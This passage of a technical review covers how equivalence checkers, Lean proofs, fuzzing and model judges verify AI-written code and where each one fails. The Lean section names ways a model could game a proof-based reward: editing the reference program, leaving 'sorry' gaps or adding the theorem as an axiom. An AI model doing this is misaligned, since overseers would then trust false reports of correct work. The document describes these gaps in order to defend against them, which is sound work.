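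Checkers can avoid tolerances by treating floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. Reordering a sum then does not change the result, but a wrong sign in the variance formula still does. The weakness of this approach is that it ignores rounding and overflow.

The softmax function shows what this can let through. It turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

yᵢ = e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + … + e^xₙ).

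Careful implementations of softmax subtract the largest score, M, from every score before exponentiating. This divides the top and bottom of the fraction by e^M, so the careful and direct versions are equal over the real numbers, but they can differ greatly in floating-point arithmetic. For the scores 100 and 100, the careful version gives each a weight of 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the direct version computes e^100, which is too large to represent, so it divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN. A model could use a proof over the real numbers to replace the careful version with the direct one, so such a proof needs to come with ordinary floating-point tests, including some on very large and very small inputs.

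### Checking AI-written GPU kernels

Treating floating-point numbers as real numbers has made it practical to check GPU kernels, which are functions that thousands of threads run in parallel on a graphics processor. A reference to check a kernel against is nearly always available, as Vu and Tan point out, because developers keep rewriting the same few dozen operations for new chips and number formats.

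Driscoll and colleagues built a checker called Volta that runs both kernels on symbols and produces a formula for each element of the output. Array sizes must be fixed, and branches and memory addresses cannot depend on the data. Every loop then runs a known number of times, so Volta needs no loop invariants, but each proof covers only the array sizes it checked. Volta compares two formulas by rewriting them in a standard form built from polynomials and exponentials.

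Volta proved that three matrix multiplication kernels written by Anthropic's Claude Code were equivalent to a simple reference, taking less than a minute for each. The matrices had 4,096 rows and columns. It also proved the equivalence of an image-processing kernel that language models had optimised over 13 rounds. For FlashAttention, a fast way to compute a central operation in language models, Z3 could not decide equivalence for even one output element. Volta's own method took less than three minutes to prove equivalence for all the elements it compared.

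These were selected examples. Volta also compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes that the other blocks behave the same way, so it could miss an error that occurs only at the far edge of an array.

Two later studies covered many more kernels. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) checked AI-written programs that had passed the tests in KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU code. Vu and Tan checked kernels from 41 open-source projects. Both studies treated floating-point numbers as real numbers.

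| Outcome | Biberstein and colleagues: AI-written programs | Vu and Tan: production kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6,988 | 2,408 |
| No difference found | 3,341 (48%) | 1,698 (71%) |
| Bug or possible bug | 600 (9%) | 197 (8%) |
| Out of time | 1,175 (17%) | 14 (1%) |
| Unsupported | 1,872 (27%) | 499 (21%) |

The timeouts are a limit of cost, and most of the unsupported cases are a limit of modelling that more engineering could reduce.

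"No difference found" means something different in each column. Vu and Tan's tool, Racer, had proved each of those kernels equivalent to its reference for at least one set of array sizes. Biberstein and colleagues' tool, Dirigo, may have checked as few as five output elements. It checks one element at a time, using Z3 to look for an input that makes the two programs differ there. Given more time, Dirigo proved 1,646 programs (24% of the total) correct at every element. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that the slowest programs would take up to seven years.

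Checking a few elements is still good evidence, because most of the bugs found this way affected the whole output. Of the 226 bugs that Dirigo found by comparing outputs, 213 appeared at every element it sampled. The other 374 were errors such as threads interfering with one another, which Dirigo found while running the kernels on symbolic inputs.

In one of the buggy programs, a loop stopped one iteration early and left out half of a sum. Random tests missed the bug because they produced strongly negative sums, and the program then applied GELU, which is almost flat for such inputs. Over 400,000 sampled outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, well within the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01. To expose the bug, the solver only had to find inputs that made the sum less negative.

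Training on these tests would have rewarded all 600 buggy programs. The 9% figure may not be typical of AI-written kernels, however, because the dataset contains many near-duplicates and the study covered only the benchmark's second level, where the bugs came from 68 of the 100 tasks. Dirigo also reported 221 differences that it could not reproduce by running the programs. A training reward should treat such reports as inconclusive.

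Vu and Tan found 82 bugs in the production kernels, 76 of them new. They estimate that even testing every possible input would catch only 47 of the 82 if the tests used the usual tolerance and compared only the declared outputs. Many of the others involved memory that the tests did not examine.

### Memory and pointers

A pointer holds a memory address. Two pointers alias when they refer to the same memory, which can make a harmless-looking rewrite wrong. Suppose a function adds the number at address q to the number at address p, then does it again. A model replaces the two additions with one that adds twice the number at q. If p and q are different addresses and both contain 1, each version leaves 3 at p. If p and q are the same address, the old code changes the 1 to 2 and then to 4, but the new code still leaves 3.

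To catch this, a checker can represent memory as one large array. After the program writes v at address a, a read from address b follows the rule

if a = b, the result is v; otherwise it is whatever b contained before.

The solver has to cover both cases, same address or different, for every earlier write that might affect a read, so checking code with many pointers quickly takes a lot of computation. A precondition that the pointers p and q differ removes the extra cases, but then every caller has to satisfy it.

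Memory allocation makes equivalence harder to define. When a program requests memory for a new object, the system chooses the address, so two correct versions may place the same object at different addresses. The checker should therefore match up the objects and compare their contents. This comparison is not enough if the address affects the output, as when the program prints an address or sorts records by their location in memory. Refinement is then the better requirement, because it lets the new version use any address that the old one could have received.

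Rose and Bansal apply this idea to local variables in Dynamo, a tool that compares C functions with the machine code a compiler produces from them. In the C version, a new variable can have any suitably aligned address that does not overlap with memory already in use. In machine code, the same variable is part of the stack, a region that also holds function arguments and temporary values. Dynamo adds notes to the machine code to show where each variable's lifetime begins and ends. It then combines the two versions into a product program that runs them in step, and tries to prove that matching variables have the same contents.

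Rose and Bansal tested Dynamo on 18 small programs with difficult uses of local memory, such as arrays whose size is known only when the program runs. They compiled each program with three compilers, and Dynamo validated 45 of the 54 results. It failed six times because it could not find a suitable invariant, twice because the solver ran out of time, and once because it could not place its notes correctly. Describing most memory regions by their first and last addresses, instead of recording the owner of every address, raised the number of successes from 37 to 45, so a better model of memory can also reduce the computation needed.

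Dynamo also validated 60 of the 72 functions in the compression program bzip2 at the compiler's first level of optimisation and 54 at the second. With several optimisations turned off, it validated 64, which took about four hours of processor time. The remaining eight functions each had more than 190 machine instructions. Dynamo does not support changes that span several functions, so it could not validate many of the refactorings that move code around.

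Memory can also act as a hidden input or output. Vu and Tan describe a kernel that adds its results to a memory cell without first setting it to zero. If the cell contains c, the kernel returns s + c instead of the correct sum s. Tests can miss this because new memory often contains zeros. Racer represents the unknown contents with a separate symbol, which exposes the dependence. Another kernel computed its 64 output elements correctly but wrote 4,096 elements, overwriting other data. A checker that compares only the 64 declared elements would accept it.

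### Files, networks, clocks and databases

For programs that communicate with the outside world, comparing return values is not enough. The usual definition also compares their traces, which list each external call with its arguments and the reply. A program that reads a price, adds 20% tax and writes a receipt might have this trace:

read price.txt, reply 100; write 120 to receipt.txt.

Two programs are equivalent if they produce the same trace whenever they receive the same inputs and replies. Rose and Bansal treat the outside world as an unknown function of everything the program has read and written so far, which avoids modelling files or devices in detail. If both versions have made the same calls in the same order, their next calls get the same reply. Once their calls differ, the checker can assume nothing about the replies. When a program calls another function, such as one that prints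 text, Dynamo also compares the memory that function could read.

This approach is safe but strict. If the old code reads a settings file twice and the new code reads it once and remembers the contents, their traces differ. To accept the change, the checker needs a model in which a file stays the same between two reads. Each such assumption makes more rewrites provable but can also let errors through:

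| Service | Convenient assumption | Harmful change that the checker could then accept |
|---|---|---|
| File | No other program changes it | Continuing to use old settings after an administrator has updated them |
| Network | Every request succeeds | Removing the code that retries a failed request |
| Clock | Every reading gives the same time | Breaking the code that stops a request after 30 seconds |
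| Database | No other user is active | Checking a balance and withdrawing money in two separate steps |

In the database example, suppose an account holds 100 euros and two requests arrive together, each for 80. The old code checks the balance and withdraws the money as one indivisible operation, so the second request fails. In the new code, both requests can read the balance before either withdraws money, so the bank can pay out 160 euros. If the model includes only one user, the two versions always behave the same.

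These limits come from the modelling, so a more powerful solver would not remove them. The assumptions become part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to be true. Leaving a service out of the trace is even riskier. If the trace omits file operations, for example, a new version of the program could delete a file without changing the result of the comparison.

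Kachroo and colleagues fix the scope of each comparison in writing before it starts, listing the allowed inputs, the behaviour to compare, the assumptions about outside services and the rules for timeouts. Their tool relies on a language model's judgement, not proof, but a formal checker could use the same kind of list. This would prevent anyone from later dismissing a real difference as out of scope.

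### Threads and random choices

A program with several threads can produce different traces from the same input, depending on which thread runs first. If one thread prints A and another prints B, the output may be AB or BA. The checker then has to compare sets of traces, and refinement requires

traces of Q ⊆ traces of P.

A new version that always prints AB passes, but the reverse change fails because it adds BA.

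This takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible orders. Two threads can interleave in 184,756 ways if each has 10 steps, and in about 138 billion ways if each has 20.

Many GPU kernels avoid this problem because their threads synchronize at barriers, points that no thread may pass until the others arrive. Driscoll and colleagues proved that Volta needs to check only one thread order for the kernels it accepts. If it finds no deadlock and no data race (threads accessing the same memory without coordination while at least one of them writes) in that order, every other order gives the same formulas. They checked the central step of the proof in the proof assistant Agda.

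Volta's check found data races in three of the seven kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. Those kernels assumed that threads in the same group of 32 always advance together, which NVIDIA's newer systems no longer guarantee. Code like this can pass every test on one machine and fail on another.

The result does not extend to ordinary software in which threads wait for messages or compete for locks. Volta rejects kernels that use more flexible forms of coordination, and Racer rejects some kernels for the same reason.

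A proof over the real numbers also doesn't guarantee reproducible results. When several threads add to the same total, Racer combines their additions in any order, since the order doesn't matter for real numbers. With floating-point numbers, however, the total can change slightly from one run to the next.

The definition of refinement does not fully handle random choices, because sets of traces record which results can occur but not how often. Suppose a function may return any 128-bit number and other code uses the result as a secret key. A new version that always returns 7 is a valid refinement, because 7 was one of the allowed results, but anyone who reads the code then knows the key. To reject this change, the checker would have to compare probabilities.

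### Running time, memory use and timing leaks

The usual definition of equivalence also leaves out how a program reaches its result, including how long it takes, so rewarding speed requires a separate measurement. Vu and Tan note that an equivalent GPU kernel has no value unless it is faster, because a working version already exists.

Equivalence checking can also miss differences in memory use. One program may process a 50-gigabyte file line by line while another loads the whole file first. They produce the same output unless the second runs out of memory. Dynamo assumes that the machine code always has enough stack space, so it would not report a version that crashes because it overflows the stack. A checker could include a memory limit in its definition of equivalence, but it would then need an accurate model of how much memory each operation uses.

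Timing can reveal secrets even when the output is correct. Suppose a server compares a 16-byte access code with the correct one. The old version always examines all 16 bytes, and a model speeds it up by making it stop at the first wrong byte. Both versions return the same answer for every input, so an equivalence checker proves them equivalent. But the new version takes slightly longer for each additional leading byte that is correct. An attacker who can measure this difference can work out the code one byte at a time, with at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2^128.

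Detecting the leak requires a different definition. Let L(p, s) be the list of branches the new program takes and memory addresses it uses, where p is the public input and s is the secret. The requirement is

for every p and any two secrets s and s′, L(p, s) = L(p, s′).

This rule compares two runs of the new program and does not involve the old version. The version that stops early fails because how many times it loops depends on the secret. Even this rule relies on a model of the hardware. On some processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others, so L would also have to record the numbers that the program divides.

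## Having a language model write the equivalence proof

When an SMT solver runs out of time, the user can do little to help it. With a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes the argument and the program checks it. The argument can use algebra and induction, so it can handle multiplications and unbounded loops that a solver cannot. Until recently, writing such arguments took experts years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models can now do much of this writing.

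### Why an unreliable prover is acceptable

Lean breaks each proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every one. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, which is why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of language models. If the model makes up an invalid step, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again. Bad guesses waste time and tokens but cannot get a false theorem accepted. A weak prover therefore increases false rejects but not false accepts.

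Having a language model write the equivalence proof only works if the model cannot change what it has to prove. A model that could edit the reference program could replace it with a copy of its own code, making the proof trivial. It could also leave a gap with Lean's placeholder "sorry", or add the theorem itself as an axiom. Whoever runs the check therefore has to lock the theorem and both program definitions before proving starts, then confirm that the finished proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's standard axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the same precautions for a much larger proof by Claude. That proof uses only the three standard axioms, and a comparison tool confirmed that its theorem statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

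The kernel also cannot check whether the definitions describe the real world. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. In equivalence checking, the reference program takes the place of the specification, but the model of the programming language, which defines what each instruction does, still has to be right.

### Trivet leaves only the hard steps to the model

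Liao and colleagues built Trivet, the tool that proved the ten LLVM rewrites on which Alive2 had run out of time. Trivet produces Lean proofs that a new function refines an old one. An ordinary program writes the routine cases about undefined behaviour, which make up much of each proof, and leaves gaps, called typed holes, for the steps that depend on the particular rewrite. GPT-5.5 then fills in the holes, each of which has an exact statement of what the model must prove.

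One of their examples is a generalised version of a real LLVM rewrite. The inputs a and b are unsigned integers of w bits, and T is a constant calculated from w. The old code computes

y = b + (T − 1) + a

and tests whether y < T. The new code tests whether a + b < 1. All the additions have the "no unsigned wrap" flag, so an overflow gives poison. There is also a precondition: y and T must have the same sign when read as signed numbers.

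Trivet first splits off the cases in which the old code has no ordinary result:

- If an input is poison or one of the old additions overflows, the old result is poison. The new code then only has to avoid immediate undefined behaviour, which it always does.
- If the precondition fails, the old code has immediate undefined behaviour and there is nothing to prove.

In the remaining case, the model must fill two holes by proving that the new addition doesn't overflow and that the two tests give the same answer.

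A short argument fills both. If T were 0, T − 1 would wrap to the largest w-bit number, and the old additions could avoid overflow only if a and b were both 0. Then y would also be the largest w-bit number, which is −1 when read as a signed number, so its sign would differ from T's and the precondition would fail. T is therefore at least 1, so a + b is at most y and fits in w bits. Subtracting T − 1 from both sides of y < T gives a + b < 1. The argument does not depend on w, so one proof covers every width, whereas Alive2 would have to check each width separately.

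While the model works on the holes, a second branch looks for a counterexample. The model proposes a width and some inputs, and an ordinary program evaluates both versions in Lean. If the results break the refinement rule, the program turns them into a proof that the rewrite is wrong. The model gets up to five attempts. As soon as the kernel accepts a proof from either branch, Trivet stops the other. Without the second branch, a failed proof wouldn't show whether the rewrite was wrong or the model just hadn't found the right argument.

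Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 rewrites from LLVM's public repository, with a two-hour limit for each:

| Rewrites | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, loop-free, fixed width | 30 of 30 proved | 20 of 30 proved |
| Valid, loop-free, any width | 30 of 30 proved | not supported |
| Invalid, loop-free, fixed width | 30 of 30 refuted | 29 of 30 refuted |
| Invalid, loop-free, any width | 30 of 30 refuted | not supported |
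| Valid, with a loop | 14 of 14 proved | not run |
| Invalid, with a loop | 13 of 14 refuted | not run |

Trivet proved all 74 valid rewrites and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because half of the rewrites are any-width versions of the other half.

The model missed one incorrect rewrite, which replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. If x is poison and n is 0, the loop never runs and the old code returns 0, but the new code multiplies by x and returns poison. The model used up its attempts in about five minutes without finding this input.

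Trivet is much slower than Alive2 on easy rewrites. On the 15 valid ones that Alive2 proved in under a second each, Trivet's median time was nearly eight minutes. Trivet proved all 15 hard ones, taking between 3 and 21 minutes on each. It therefore makes sense to run the solver first with a short time limit and use the model only on the rewrites it leaves undecided.

Having the ordinary program prepare an outline of the proof also makes the process much cheaper. When the model had to write each proof from scratch, it proved only 47 of the 60 valid loop-free rewrites. On those 47, the outline cut the mean cost per proof from $13.23 to $1.47. Across all the rewrites that both set-ups settled, including invalid ones and those with loops, the saving was 88%. Refuting a loop-free rewrite cost about 8 cents with the outline. Even at $1.47 each, 100,000 proofs would cost about $147,000, which would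 make them an expensive reward for a large training run.

### Trivet's limits on loops and undefined values

Trivet's proofs about loops cover any number of iterations, but it accepts only one arrangement, in which the old function has a single simple loop and the new one has none. In one example, the old code divides n by a, then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The new code returns n / (a × b). If x is what remains and q is the count so far, the model needs an invariant, and it supplied

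q + x / b = n / (a × b),

with every division rounding down. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the loop starts with x = 33 and q = 0, and both sides equal 8. After one subtraction, x is 29 and q is 1, and the left side is 1 + 7 = 8. The loop stops when x is less than b, at which point x / b is 0 and q is the answer.

If both versions contain loops, the proof also has to align the loops, and the outline would change with the structure of each program. Liao and colleagues leave this to future work. Trivet also handles only integer instructions, not memory operations or floating-point arithmetic, and does not support undef, a value that LLVM is phasing out. These restrictions exclude most functions that a coding agent would edit.

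### Faster programs with proofs of equality

Ye and colleagues avoid the difficulties of LLVM's memory and undefined behaviour by working with programs written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. An agent receives a working function f, which is the only standard of correctness, and has to produce a faster function g with a proof that f(x) = g(x) for every valid input.

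GPT-5.6 Sol was first given the 189 reference solutions from Verina, a benchmark of programming exercises in Lean. It found faster versions of 156 and proved each one equal to the original. Half of the 189 functions gained less than 12% in speed, but a few became thousands of times faster because the model changed the algorithm. The original solutions were written for clarity and mostly used lists, which left plenty of room for improvement.

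One of these exercises is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For [3, 1, 2, 5] the answer is 3, from 1, 2 and 5. The old code tries both taking and skipping each element in turn, so an increasing list of 30 elements produces more than a billion branches. The agent's version works from the end of the list and records in a table the longest increasing subsequence that starts at each position. This takes at most about 900 steps for the same list. The new code ran more than 4,000 times faster than the old code.

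The two programs share no intermediate results. The old one keeps track of the last element taken, while the new one looks up positions in a table. The agent connected them with a lemma that, for every remaining part of the list and every possible last element, a table lookup gives the same answer as the old recursion. Induction on the list then proves that the programs agree on lists of any length, whereas a checker that unrolled the recursion could cover only short ones.

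The agent can also prove a version that is correct only on certain inputs. Suppose a fast function g matches f whenever a property P holds, for example when a list is already sorted. The agent can then write

h(x) = g(x) if P(x) holds, and f(x) otherwise.

The function h equals f on every input, so the proof doesn't rely on callers passing only inputs that satisfy P. However, h has to test P on each call.

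A failed proof search is less informative here than in Trivet. Ye and colleagues point out that the failure doesn't show whether the agent's rewrite is wrong or its proof is incomplete. The agent can change either, so it may abandon a fast, correct program whose equivalence is hard to prove and choose a simpler one.

### Where the proof stops and testing begins

Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues built Aqueduct, a system of agents that translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. They ran it on 40 open-source projects and optimised 17 of the resulting ports. The agents produced 92 faster functions with equality proofs. The ports became faster in 47 of 51 test scenarios, and the geometric mean speedup across all 51 was 12%.

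Only part of the path from the original program to the optimised one has a proof:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Original program to Lean port | Differential testing: run both on the same inputs and compare |
| Lean function to faster Lean function | Kernel-checked proof for every input |
| Lean code to running program | Trust in Lean's compiler and runtime |
| File access and other input and output | No equality proof; the agents optimise only functions without such effects |

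The first link is the weakest. Across all 40 projects, Aqueduct's ports passed 16,345 of the 18,642 hidden tests that the original programs passed, or 87.68%. A single agent without Aqueduct's repeated testing and repair reached 68.17%. Most of Aqueduct's advantage came from nine projects where the single agent's port passed no tests. The rest came largely from details such as rare combinations of options, malformed inputs and the exact wording of error messages.

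Even a port that passed every test could differ from its original. Ye and colleagues planted 190 small faults in the original programs, and the tests Aqueduct generated caught only 101. Any error in a port becomes part of the reference, and the equality proofs then guarantee that the optimised version has the same error.

The ports are also slower than the original programs. Even after optimisation, they ran at about 15% of the originals' speed on average and were faster in only three of the 51 scenarios.

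Ye and colleagues suggest a more practical route for Rust. An existing tool, Aeneas, translates a subset of Rust into Lean functions. An agent could edit the Rust code, translate the old and new versions, and prove the two translations equal. The developer would keep running Rust at full speed, and the proof would rely on the translator being correct, instead of the tested port. This is closer to what a reviewer of AI-written changes needs, but it works only for that subset of Rust.

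### Proofs for deployed smart contracts

Another way to avoid relying on a port is to prove properties of the code that runs. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou do this for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum runs each contract as compiled bytecode of at most 24,576 bytes, which nobody can change after deployment. A long proof is more worthwhile for a small program that never changes and may control a large amount of money.

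The EquiVM framework compares bytecode with a written specification, not with an older version of the program. The specification is a short program in a language called Stele. A script drafts it from the contract's source code, and an agent completes it and tests it against the bytecode. The theorem is a refinement: for every call, either the specification allows the result and final account data that the bytecode produces, or the bytecode runs out of gas (Ethereum's fee for computation).

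Agents proved 35 real contracts, with a total of 11,146 lines of source code. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou recorded the cost in detail for nine of the largest, all proved with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five of them show the range:

| Contract | Source lines | Proof lines | Human prompts | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | 112 | 19,879 | 2 | 0.5 million | 6 hours |
| Morpho Blue | 503 | 84,090 | 1 | 1.4 million | 14 hours |
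| Safe | 657 | 58,986 | 2 | 1.4 million | 18 hours |
| Uniswap v3 pool | 1,611 | 162,053 | 1 | 3.7 million | 30 hours |
| MetaMorpho | 1,305 | 199,933 | 5 | 3.7 million | 35 hours |

The nine proofs took about 20 million output tokens, or roughly 2,400 per line of source code. The model also read about 95 million tokens of new input and 3.8 billion of cached input, which is text it had already processed. The whole evaluation fitted within one month of two $200 subscriptions, but a flat-rate price is a poor guide to what the computation cost to provide.

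The finished proofs contain about 115 lines for each line of source code, and scripts generated roughly half of those lines. Lean takes 4 to 46 minutes to check each proof. That much proof-writing and checking is reasonable for a contract that manages other people's savings, but far too much for a reward that has to score thousands of attempts.

Repairing a proof after a change is much faster than writing it. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou applied four changes from the Safe contract's history, one after another. Each repair took between 39 minutes and 1 hour 41 minutes from a single prompt, compared with 18 hours for the original proof. Repairing the proof for a new optimiser setting took 28 minutes, but repairing it for a different compilation method took 11 hours because the switch reorganised most of the bytecode.

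The optimiser experiment also comes close to an equivalence proof. The specification of the contract stayed the same, so the old and new bytecode both refine it. Wherever the specification allows only one result, the two versions must agree, except on calls that run out of gas. A team could check successive refactorings this way, with one long proof at the start and a short repair after each change.

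The comparison ignores gas use, error messages and events (the log entries that other software reads to follow a contract's activity). A change that logged the wrong amount could therefore pass. Four of the nine theorems also have side conditions. Most of these exclude situations that cannot occur, such as a call with more gas than any block can supply, but the one for Curve's LlamaLend vault assumes that certain stored addresses are in standard form.

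The work also exposed faults in code that people normally trust. Two correct proofs stalled because the model of Ethereum's machine returned empty data for any memory read of 264 bytes or more. A different fault could have let a wrong proof through. While preparing two specifications, agents ran into a known compiler bug that random tests had missed and that can leave old data in storage.

The proofs also use a Lean feature called native_decide, which runs a computation outside the kernel and accepts the answer as an axiom. This adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou needed native_decide for large byte arrays, but Ye and colleagues forbid it.

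### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest project so far proves a simpler property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software on large numbers of generated inputs. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). This is about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but proofs about individual machine instructions tend to be long, so the two line counts are not directly comparable as measures of reasoning.

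The theorems cover 239 small test programs, each of which passes arbitrary bytes to part of a library. They guarantee that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply only to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The libraries may still have bugs in other functions, or bugs that appear only when the code is called in other ways. Even so, the work found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

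The theorem does not establish equivalence, because a decompression library that returned the wrong file without crashing would satisfy it, and so would a rewrite that ignored its input and exited. The project shows that models can produce proofs about existing compiled code in bulk, but not how often they could prove that two versions of a library give the same results. That would require reasoning about what the code computes as well as whether it stays within its memory.

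The RISC-V model also limits practical use, because most servers and desktop computers run on x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process running one x86 program from start to finish, including the standard C library built into it. Because the proof applies to the finished binary, nobody has to trust the compiler, and the same method can cover programs written in many languages.

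A no-crash proof can become an equivalence proof if a test program runs the old and new versions of a function on the same input and asserts that their outputs match. Proving that the assertion never fails would prove the two versions equivalent for every input within the size limit, provided neither run can affect the other. The theorem would have the same form as those for the 123 libraries, but the proof would be harder because the model would have to relate two computations.

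## Using fuzzing and model judgement where no proof is found

An inconclusive verdict is weak evidence that the new code is correct, because solvers usually refute wrong code more easily than they prove code correct. But PASDA wrongly labelled some pairs as equivalent without proof, so an undecided change still needs another check, such as running both versions on many inputs or having a model judge the code.

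### Running both versions on generated inputs

Differential fuzzing runs the old and new code on many generated inputs and compares the outputs. A difference is as conclusive as a solver's counterexample, but agreement is weaker evidence. If the versions differ on a share p of the inputs that the generator produces, n independent runs all miss the difference with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If fuzzing tests a program on 2,000 random inputs, the chance of missing a bug is about 14% if the bug affects one input in 1,000, and 99.8% if it affects one in a million.

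In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer had six models rewrite 364 Python programs to make them faster or simpler. They told the models to return a program unchanged if they could not improve it safely. A fuzzer generated 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each complete program. Of the 3,538 rewrites that compiled and did not time out, 933 (26%) gave a different output from the original on at least one input. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 19%, and Codestral the highest, 35%.

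The exercises' own tests missed 202 of the 933. The last column below assumes that every equivalent rewrite passes its tests:

| Exercises | Tests per exercise | Rewrites | Changed behaviour | Changed behaviour but passed the tests | Wrong share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 | 5.6% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 | 6.8% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 | 9.6% |
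| All | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 | 7.2% |

About 7% of the rewrites that pass the tests are therefore wrong, and the true share is probably higher because fuzzing misses some differences too. More tests did not help much. APPS has the most tests per exercise, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of broken rewrites than those in the other two sets, perhaps because many of its tests follow the same paths through the code.

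The six models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones probably break less code. If a model broke only 5% of programs and the tests missed the same proportion of the failures, about 1.1% of the passing rewrites would be wrong.

Fuzzing needs code that runs and a generator that produces valid inputs. Both are easy to arrange for a programming exercise but much harder for a web service that depends on a database and several other services.

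### Having a model compare the two versions

A language model can compare programs that cannot be run. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Many of the pairs come from tools that also establish whether the two programs are equivalent. For example, a superoptimizer, which searches for faster machine code, proved that its output matched the original. Other pairs are Python solutions to the same exercise, which count as equivalent if the exercise website accepted both.

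The best of 17 models, o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It often failed to recognise equivalent programs that looked very different. On GPU code, it identified 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. After o3-mini had correctly judged one GPU pair equivalent, Li and colleagues made a small but dangerous edit, removing a barrier that keeps the threads in step, and o3-mini still called the programs equivalent. The final version of the paper, by Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), covers 19 models, and the best scores in the two hardest categories are 63.8% and 76.2%.

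*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) later tested o4-mini on two of the Python categories. The model scored 91% on pairs that differed only in variable names and 82% on pairs people had written independently.

The 82% is hard to interpret because many of the labels are wrong. For 111 of the 200 pairs labelled equivalent in that category, Kachroo and colleagues found inputs on which the two programs give different outputs. In one pair, both programs add up the first n digits after the decimal point of a / b, but one uses exact long division and the other uses floating-point arithmetic. For 10 / 3 and n = 16, the first returns 48, while the second returns 50 because its floating-point result ends in a 5. If all the inputs they found are valid for their exercises, a judge that was always right would agree with at most 72%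 of the labels, and o4-mini must have agreed with nearly 40 wrong labels to score 82%.

Newer models are close to perfect at judging whether two short programs are equivalent. In *CodeWalk* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 98.8% of single pairs and Kimi-K3 on 95.3%. The benchmark also chains several pairs into two longer programs, which are equivalent only if every pair is. With ten pairs, accuracy fell to 72.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.3% for Kimi-K3. Both models still spotted nearly all the differences, but they recognised only about half of the equivalent programs, compared with more than 97% for single pairs. Judging each of the ten parts separately with 97% accuracy, they would still have recognised about 74% of the equivalent programs (0.97^10).

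These mistakes are false rejects, which do less harm in training than false accepts. But other judges make false accepts. Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini accepted more non-equivalent programs when the exercises were harder, and that its answer to the same question could change between runs. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2026) reports that even simple rewrites significantly reduce accuracy. *SCRBench* (2026) points out that a correct yes or no doesn't show that the model understood the change.

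Making a judge write down its evidence before it answers can improve its verdicts. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 pairs of patches for the same bug. The model could read the whole project but not run it. A template required it to state what each patch changed and trace every test through both versions before giving a verdict. In one example from Django, a web framework, both patches appear to return the last two digits of a year. Without the template, the model assumed that one of them called Python's built-in `format` function. With the template, it traced the call and found that the file defines its own `format`, which fails when given a number.

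On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% but used 2.8 times as many steps. The published percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. False rejects fell from 22 to 7, while false accepts, the more harmful kind of error, fell only from 15 to 12.

"Equivalent" in this study means that both patches pass and fail the same tests, though they may behave differently on other inputs. The judge therefore predicts test results, which is useful when setting up a project to run its tests takes a lot of resources. On 200 patches by an AI agent, it predicted whether each would match the human fix's test results with 93.0% accuracy, compared with 87.0% without the template and 73% for a simple measure of text similarity.

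The table below gives the error rates behind some of these results and J = 1 − a − b, which measures whether a model can still learn despite random errors. The exercise results come from a set of human-written Python solutions that Sun and colleagues collected. The labels in that set also depend on tests.

| Judge | Task | Different pairs accepted (a) | Equivalent pairs rejected (b) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
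| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hard patch pairs | 21% | 22% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with template | Hard patch pairs | 17% | 7% | 0.76 |
| o4-mini | Python exercises | 7% | 20% | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Python exercises | 7% | 34% | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | Python exercises | 98% | 0% | 0.02 |

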